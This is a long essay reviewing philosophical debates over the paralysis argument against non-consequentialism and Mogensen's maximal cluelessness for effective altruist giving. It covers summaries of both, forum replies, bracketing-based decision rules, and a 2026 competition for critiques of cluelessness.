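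The arms trader is awkward for this view, because the civilians are in the same danger whoever sells the weapons. A non-consequentialist could still condemn the sale as knowingly helping a murderer. Shaking the box of dice is harder to condemn, because if the dice pick both the victim and the person they save at random from the same population, shaking the box raises nobody's risk either. MacAskill thinks that anyone who permits the drive must also permit shaking the box. Robert Wiblin, who leans towards consequentialism, found the idea "a bit horrifying". It is uncomfortable, but much easier to accept than a duty to stay still even if you starve.

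The argument may also use the idea of causing harm too broadly. Suppose you pull out in front of a burglar, who arrives late and breaks into a different house. The second household wouldn't have been burgled if you had stayed at home, but hardly anyone would say you harmed them. When we say that something caused a harm, we usually mean that it made such harm more likely, and your driving didn't make burglary more likely. MacAskill and Mogensen grant that "doing harm" can sound wrong when the harm comes about through another person's actions, but they attribute this to what the words suggest in conversation. That doesn't seem to explain the case fully, because even if you had known your trip might redirect a burglar, you would hardly have had a strong reason to stay off the road.

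### Whether staying still avoids doing harm

Jonathan Bennett's account of doing and allowing poses another problem for the argument. Roughly, you make something happen if only a few of the ways you could have moved would have led to it, and you allow it if most of them would have. If you walk past a drowning man, you allow his death, because he would also have drowned if you had danced or made a rude gesture. If you strangle him, you make his death happen, because only a few kinds of movement would have killed him.

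Staying perfectly still is also a very particular way to behave, and it leads to a particular future. On Bennett's account, you seem to make that future happen, just as you do when you go out. In the illustration, staying still would also score −9,000, and going out would be better by the value of the groceries. Non-consequentialists would then have to say either that everything we do is wrong or that we may choose the least wrong option.

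Many philosophers reject Bennett's account because of how it treats stillness. In one well-known case, Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room. If he stays still, dust will settle on an electrical circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Bennett's account implies that Henry kills Bill by staying still, but it seems more natural to say that he lets Bill die.

MacAskill and Mogensen also argue that a whole future can depend on your staying still even if no single event in it does. Suppose that staying still leads to three deaths, and each other option leads to two of those three, with the pair varying by option. Only the combination of all three depends on your staying still, so you merely allow each death. They admit that this is hard to grasp, and it does not fit well with their own premises. If small changes affect who is conceived as easily as they say, a particular person born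 two centuries from now would exist under almost none of your other options.

MacAskill and Mogensen concede that staying still can sometimes kill someone. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who can't breathe under your weight, you kill them by staying there, rather than merely allowing them to die. MacAskill and Mogensen are therefore not fully confident that their argument implies we must stay still, though they think it is up to non-consequentialists to show that it doesn't. If it doesn't, it may imply something almost as bad, such as that we must follow every impulse and never make plans. Moving to a bomb shelter wouldn't avoid the problem, because getting there and stocking it would affect other people. Nye points out that if even the effects of our bodily processes count as harm we do, the constraint against doing harm may require suicide.

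The argument's claims about stillness and risk are the most open to challenge. The facts about conception are hard to dispute, and non-consequentialists can't easily drop the harm-benefit asymmetry without giving up their verdict on Rescue. They can more easily deny that stillness has a special status, or that the asymmetry applies when nobody's risk goes up. Either denial would be enough to avoid paralysis, and the one about risk seems easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a disputed theory of action.

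80,000 Hours later interviewed Mogensen about deontology, the family of views that includes constraints on harming. He was sympathetic to W. D. Ross's view that promoting good outcomes is one source of moral reasons among several, and he took seriously the intuition that we must not kill one person for their organs to save five. But he didn't think constraints on harming people for the greater good had much practical relevance to current debates in effective altruism. If the paralysis argument were sound, these constraints would be relevant to almost every decision.

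Mogensen also said he was probably more sceptical than others of the claim that acts are right mainly because of their possible effects on the long-run future. He was attracted to the view that nobody has a duty to create happy people just to increase welfare. Someone who shares that view may be unwilling to count all the lives that human survival makes possible as benefits that make up for deaths. Without those lives, it is much harder to avoid paralysis.

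## What the summaries of 2022 and 2024 say, and the replies since

Someone who had read only Southan's summary of *The paralysis argument* might take the paper mainly as a case for working on the long-run future. Kruus's summary of *Maximal cluelessness*, read without the paper, might instead raise doubts that such work has better support than any other kind of giving. Kruus's summary leaves an impression closer to its paper than Southan's does.

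### Southan on the paralysis argument

Southan divides the argument into six assumptions that lead to paralysis and two claims that offer a way out. The six assumptions closely follow the paper's premises. The two claims are that doing harm can be acceptable when the benefits are large enough, and that tireless work on the long-run future is our only reliable way to produce benefits that large. Non-consequentialists must therefore stay paralysed, change some of their core moral beliefs, or join consequentialists in improving the long-run future.

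Some of the examples support a smaller asymmetry than the paper's do. In Rescue, the driver must not kill one person to save five, which supports counting a death you cause for more than five deaths you prevent. Southan's ambulance must not run over one person to save two, which supports counting it for more than two. Paralysis still follows from the smaller asymmetry, but it is easier to escape. An act that causes $N$ deaths and prevents $N$ deaths needs extra benefits worth a little over $N$ lives under Southan's example, and more than $4N$ lives under Rescue.

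Southan also changes the medicine case. In the paper, you can save one person or let somebody else save five, whereas in Southan's version you can save Zoe or let Ava save Bree. With one life on each side, someone who thinks that doing good is better than allowing it could say that you should save Zoe. That answer is much harder to give when it means that four more people die. Southan warns readers that non-consequentialists aren't officially committed to this assumption.

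Southan mentions the objections that distant harms come about through complicated processes and other people's choices, and says that MacAskill and Mogensen reject them all, but doesn't give their reasons. Southan also omits the reply that MacAskill called the most promising, that a drive to the shops raises nobody's risk. The second of the three choices gets almost no attention, because Southan doesn't say which moral beliefs non-consequentialists might change. At one point Southan describes non-consequentialists as choosing between death and behaving more or less like consequentialists. MacAskill and Mogensen offer work on the long-run future as an escape from paralysis, but they regard the argument as a reason to reject at least one of its premises.

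Readers of the Southan summary on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that selling weapons to a killer seems different from causing the birth of someone who becomes a murderer. Readers also suggested giving harms less extra weight the less directly we cause them. This would avoid paralysis if the extra weight fell almost to nothing for distant harms, but then Nye's elaborate machine becomes a problem again, because killing four people through it could count as less bad than killing one directly.

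Foot gives the example of an actor who harms people by failing to turn up for a performance. If that is right, staying at home can be a way of doing harm. The example isn't a complete answer, because the actor had agreed to appear, and most people who stay at home have broken no such agreement.

### Kruus on maximal cluelessness

Kruus opens with a choice between saving a child's life for about \$5,000 and granting a wish for about \$7,500. The summary covers the Naïve Response, the maximality rule and Elga's two bets, and quotes Mogensen's admission that he is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist conclusions. It leaves out Mogensen's answer to Elga's bets and refers readers to the paper for most of the case against rival rules. Kruus writes that the maximality rule can "prefer" acts that are best on none of the probability functions. "Permit" would be more accurate, since the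 rule never requires such an act.

The evidence about bed nets loses the most detail. Kruus says we don't know how saving children affects population, or whether a larger population would be good, but leaves out the conflicting studies of fertility. Those studies help show that this is a case of complex cluelessness. Without them, a reader may wonder why the long-run effects of bed nets don't cancel out, as those of a trip to the shops do.

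Kruus represents Mogensen's view of longtermist priorities accurately. One of the four points in the closing "brief summary" is that we need more research to know what the maximality rule implies about long-term projects, but should doubt that it requires them. But Southan calls work on such projects "reliable", which is hard to reconcile with Mogensen's view that we have no good evidence that it achieves its aims.

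### A charity that spreads malaria

Chappell commented under Kruus's summary that Mogensen's argument rests on an unsupported intuition about how imprecise our beliefs must be. He thought it implied that a rational, beneficent person might just as well support a "For Malaria Foundation" as the Against Malaria Foundation, which he considered surely false.

Other readers objected that Mogensen compares giving out bed nets with granting wishes, not with spreading disease. A group that deliberately infected people would have bad indirect effects too, so it wouldn't be the exact opposite of the bed net charity. Chappell told them to imagine a charity whose every effect reverses one of the bed net charity's effects. If the bed net charity scores 10 on one probability function and −5 on another, the opposite charity scores −10 and 5. Neither is better on both functions, so the maximality rule permits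 giving to either.

Mogensen could avoid this if bed nets always did some good but sometimes less than Make-A-Wish, for example if bed nets scored 10 on one function and 0.5 on the other, and Make-A-Wish scored 1 on both. But he worries about effects as large as a change in the risk of extinction. If those effects can make bed nets worse than Make-A-Wish, they can surely make bed nets worse than nothing. One reader accepted this and said that bed nets might do more harm to farmed animals than good to people, because the people they save and their descendants will eat meat. That reader still gives to malaria charities, as part of a mixture of projects that might do good together even if no single one clearly does.

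Mogensen partly agreed with Chappell. He thought we should probably reject the argument's conclusion even though we can't immediately refute the argument, and so one of its premises must be false. He accepted the premise that our evidence fails to rule out probability functions on which bed nets do more harm than good, but he suspected that the maximality rule gives those functions too much influence.

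Another reader worried that the rule would permit too much in ordinary life. There are good self-interested reasons for and against having children, and social science rarely settles which policy is best. If each option is best according to some function, the rule permits nearly everything. That seems acceptable for having children, but less so for a government choosing between policies with very different results.

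### Weighting the functions

Chappell's solution was to give each function in the set a probability of its own. Suppose that the donor gives the first function in the example a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1-w$. Bed nets then have an overall expected value of

$$10w - 5(1-w) = 15w - 5.$$

Make-A-Wish scores 1, so the donor should choose the bed nets if $w$ is more than 0.4.

This brings back a single exact probability for everything, and with it the Naïve Response. One reader pointed this out and welcomed it. Others asked how anyone could justify a weight of 0.41 rather than 0.39. The first reader answered that you can spread your confidence over many possible weights, and that refusing to choose a number is also arbitrary, because it amounts to valuing the unknown effects at zero. The last point isn't quite right, since having no preference under the maximality rule doesn't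 mean valuing the gifts equally. But the donor still has to do something with the money, and the rule doesn't help them choose.

Chappell concluded more generally that we shouldn't think rationality requires us to have imprecise probabilities if nobody has a good way to make decisions with them. A reader suspected motivated reasoning, since what we can justifiably believe about the effects of our actions shouldn't depend on whether we like the moral results. The objection seems a fair warning against picking $w$ to get the answer one wants. It is weaker against Chappell's main argument, because philosophers often reject a set of premises when the conclusion is harder to believe than the premises.

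The same reader proposed allowing a range of weights as a compromise. Bed nets come out ahead at every weight from 0.5 to 0.9, so if those are the reasonable weights, the donor needn't choose one, though someone would still have to explain why 0.3 is unreasonable.

Mogensen had already looked for a better rule with David Thorstad in *Tough enough?* (2022), which examined a method from the research organisation RAND for making policy when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Analysts use a computer to simulate many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. "Robust satisficing" means choosing an option that is good enough across a wide range of futures or probability functions. One study of climate policy compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together, using 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the whole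 range of possible futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that under the maximality rule, a single function can block a conclusion that all the others support. If 99 functions favour bed nets and one favours Make-A-Wish, the rule still permits either gift. Γ-maximin has a similar fault because it ranks each option only by its worst score. Robust satisficing works more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins.

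It isn't clear that this would help the bed nets, because the result depends on what score the donor chooses to count as good enough. Suppose the bed nets score 10 on 99 functions and −5 on one, while Make-A-Wish scores 1 on all 100. If any score above zero is good enough, Make-A-Wish passes on 100 functions and the bed nets on 99. If the standard is 5, the bed nets pass on 99 and Make-A-Wish on none.

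Counting functions also poses a problem. In Elga's example, the probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. The part above 50% is 43% of the range measured in probabilities but 77% measured in odds, so whether "most" of the functions make rain more likely than not depends on the scale. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any measure of robustness brings back the probabilities that analysts said they couldn't provide, but think this worry may have an answer. In his reply to Chappell, Mogensen said that he and Thorstad weren't especially convinced by the rules they had studied.

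### Doubts about whether the future will be good

Buhler thinks Mogensen understates our uncertainty. Mogensen does not consider what alien civilisations might do with the parts of space humans leave alone, or important considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Buhler says these omissions make it easier for sceptics to argue that our beliefs needn't be so imprecise. He also complains that Mogensen never directly argues that the maximality rule is better than trusting one's intuitions, and that Mogensen does not justify his own belief in the usual priorities. The last complaint seems right. Mogensen's comparison with people who can't prove they are awake shows at most that a belief can survive without an answer to the sceptic, and most people have far better grounds for thinking they are awake than for ranking charities.

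Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, asks whether we know that the far future will be good at all. In its strong form, the doubt is that we are completely ignorant, and that for every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. The expected value of the far future is then zero, and the value of preventing extinction comes only from the lives of people in the near future. Kruus supports the doubt by citing the poor record of long-term forecasts. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics declined towards chance within five years.

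To see what difference this makes, Kruus takes a proposal to spend \$250 billion on health systems and so reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. The cost of saving one year of life is

$$\frac{C}{N L R},$$

where $C$ is the cost, $N$ is the expected number of catastrophes per century, $L$ is the number of life-years that a catastrophe would destroy, and $R$ is the proportion by which the risk falls. If $L$ includes the far future, it is $10^{16}$ and a year of life costs as little as 13 cents. If $L$ includes only people alive today, it is $4 \times 10^{11}$.

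Kruus calculates that the cost then rises to between \$32 and \$126 on the most favourable model, compared with about \$100 for GiveWell's top charities. But these figures seem to use 0.99 for $R$, the proportion of the risk that remains. With the correct value of 0.01, the range is \$3,125 to \$12,500. GiveWell's charities are then cheaper on every model, so Kruus's conclusion is too cautious.

A weaker doubt makes much less difference. Suppose the future holds $N$ lives, which are all good with probability $p$ and all bad otherwise. Their expected value is $(2p-1)N$. If $N$ is $10^{18}$, a probability of 50.005% is enough to make the future worth $10^{14}$ good lives.

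Mogensen would presumably ask how anyone could know that the probability is 50.005% and not 49.995%, or that it is exactly 50%. Kruus treats the far future as a case of simple cluelessness, so near effects decide the matter, and they favour bed nets. But if the evidence about the future is mixed rather than balanced, the donor again has a set of probability functions that don't settle which option is better.

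### Metanormative bracketing

Another approach is to ignore the effects we are clueless about without claiming that they cancel out. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, calls this "bracketing", the view that people should base their decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. A donor could then count the child a bed net saves and ignore the net's effects in the year 3000.

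It isn't obvious which consequences to leave out, because bed nets may be clearly good for some groups of future people and clearly bad for others. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, Clifton's colleague Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) thinks that we remain clueless on the most plausible ways of dividing up the consequences. He therefore applies bracketing to whole normative views, each of which combines a moral theory with principles about what to believe and how to decide.

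The main example is kicking a puppy. The kick might somehow inspire an onlooker to help prevent human extinction, or it might do the opposite, so an impartial consequentialist who uses the maximality rule can't say it is wrong. Suppose you give this view a weight of 90%, and give 5% to ordinary bracketing, on which only the puppy's welfare counts, and 5% to following your conscience.

Simply averaging the views doesn't work. If the effect on the rest of the world could be anything from $-B$ to $B$, and sparing the puppy is worth 1 to the puppy, the combined value of sparing it on the first two views ranges from $0.95 - 0.9B$ to $0.95 + 0.9B$. When $B$ is large, this range includes both positive and negative values, so cluelessness on one view makes the whole calculation inconclusive.

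DiGiovanni instead looks for groups of views that together give a verdict. Such a group is a "bracket-set", and it is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. Ordinary bracketing and conscience form a bracket-set, with the verdict that you shouldn't kick the puppy. Adding the clueless view would leave no verdict, so you exclude that view even though it has a weight of 90%.

With several options, the rule has two steps:

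1. Say that one act dominates another if every maximal bracket-set for the pair favours it. Forbid an act if some alternative dominates it and also dominates everything that it dominates. The second condition prevents the rule from forbidding everything when A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.
2. Compare each remaining pair by the smallest margin by which one act beats the other. Add up each act's margins, counting defeats as negative, and choose the act with the highest total. If a pair has more than one maximal bracket-set, or the views have no common scale, permit all the remaining acts.

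The rule explains why a person who accepts Mogensen's argument needn't be indifferent to cruelty. It is less clear whether the rule favours bed nets over long-term projects. Someone might also give a little weight to a view with exact probabilities, on which preventing extinction is worth trillions of lives, and expect it to settle the choice because the stakes are so high. DiGiovanni replies that numbers from different views aren't automatically on the same scale, and that exact probabilities about the far future are too poorly justified to have so much influence. DiGiovanni therefore leans towards near-term work, but doesn't think disagreeing is obviously unreasonable.

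The verdict can also depend on how you count views. In one case, an engineer who finds a dangerous fault can tell the press or report it internally. If she divides her confidence between one form of consequentialism and one form of virtue ethics, the rule permits either action. If she splits each view into two narrower ones, the rule permits only one of the actions, although her moral beliefs seem to be the same. DiGiovanni leaves this problem for later work. It doesn't threaten the verdict on kicking the puppy, because hardly any view favours that, but it could easily affect a close choice between charities.

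### The 2026 competition

By 2026 the debate had moved to an argument by DiGiovanni that centers on consequences nobody has thought of, one of the omissions Buhler had noticed. According to the *CFP* on PhilEvents, DiGiovanni holds that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to justify saying which of two actions does more good. The Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques, judged by Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni.

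Commenters on Tremlett's *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) returned to Chappell's question about exact probabilities. A critic argued that exact probabilities work well in short-term decisions and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. DiGiovanni answered that our beliefs are imprecise in both cases, but that in the short term this rarely affects what we should do. If the chance of rain is anywhere from 10% to 80%, we can still decide to take an umbrella when carrying it is little trouble. When the whole future is at stake, even a tiny range of probabilities can give both good and bad expected results.

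The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won first prize, partly for an argument about choosing at random. In the earlier example, bed nets score 10 and −5, family planning scores −5 and 10, and the maximality rule also permits Make-A-Wish, which scores 1 on both functions. If the donor can toss a coin between bed nets and family planning, the toss has an expected value of 2.5 on both functions. This is higher than Make-A-Wish's score on each, so the rule now forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. Splitting the money equally between bed nets and family planning would also rule out Make-A-Wish if half a gift does half as much good.

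This removes much of the difference between the maximality rule and the liberal rule, but the donor still isn't required to choose bed nets. It also works only if there is a second charity that does well where bed nets do badly. Clifton liked the argument but thought that being best on one function is very weak support for an action that may look terrible on another.

Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) shared second prize. Vinding objects that under the maximality rule a single dissenting function can turn a clear preference into none, and suggests that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. In the example, bed nets range from −5 to 10, with a midpoint of 2.5 and a half-width of 7.5, so they are preferable to Make-A-Wish to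 a degree of

$$\frac{2.5 - 1}{7.5 + 0} = 0.2.$$

If one more function gave bed nets a score of −8, the midpoint would fall to 1 and the preference would disappear. The formula therefore still depends heavily on extreme functions, which was Vinding's complaint about the maximality rule. Mogensen took the objections to the rule seriously, but he wasn't sure how to understand the alternative, because whether to prefer one act to another seems to be a yes-or-no question.

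The other second prize went to an essay that applies bracketing to individual people, so that an act is preferable if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. Mogensen replied that this depends on how we identify people who don't exist yet. If we invent a name for whoever would have a certain level of well-being under one option, we can make the other option look worse for that person. The judges saw promise in the winning essays, but Aldred and Tremlett report that none significantly changed the judges' minds. The prize of up to \$50,000 for an exceptional entry was not awarded and remains open.
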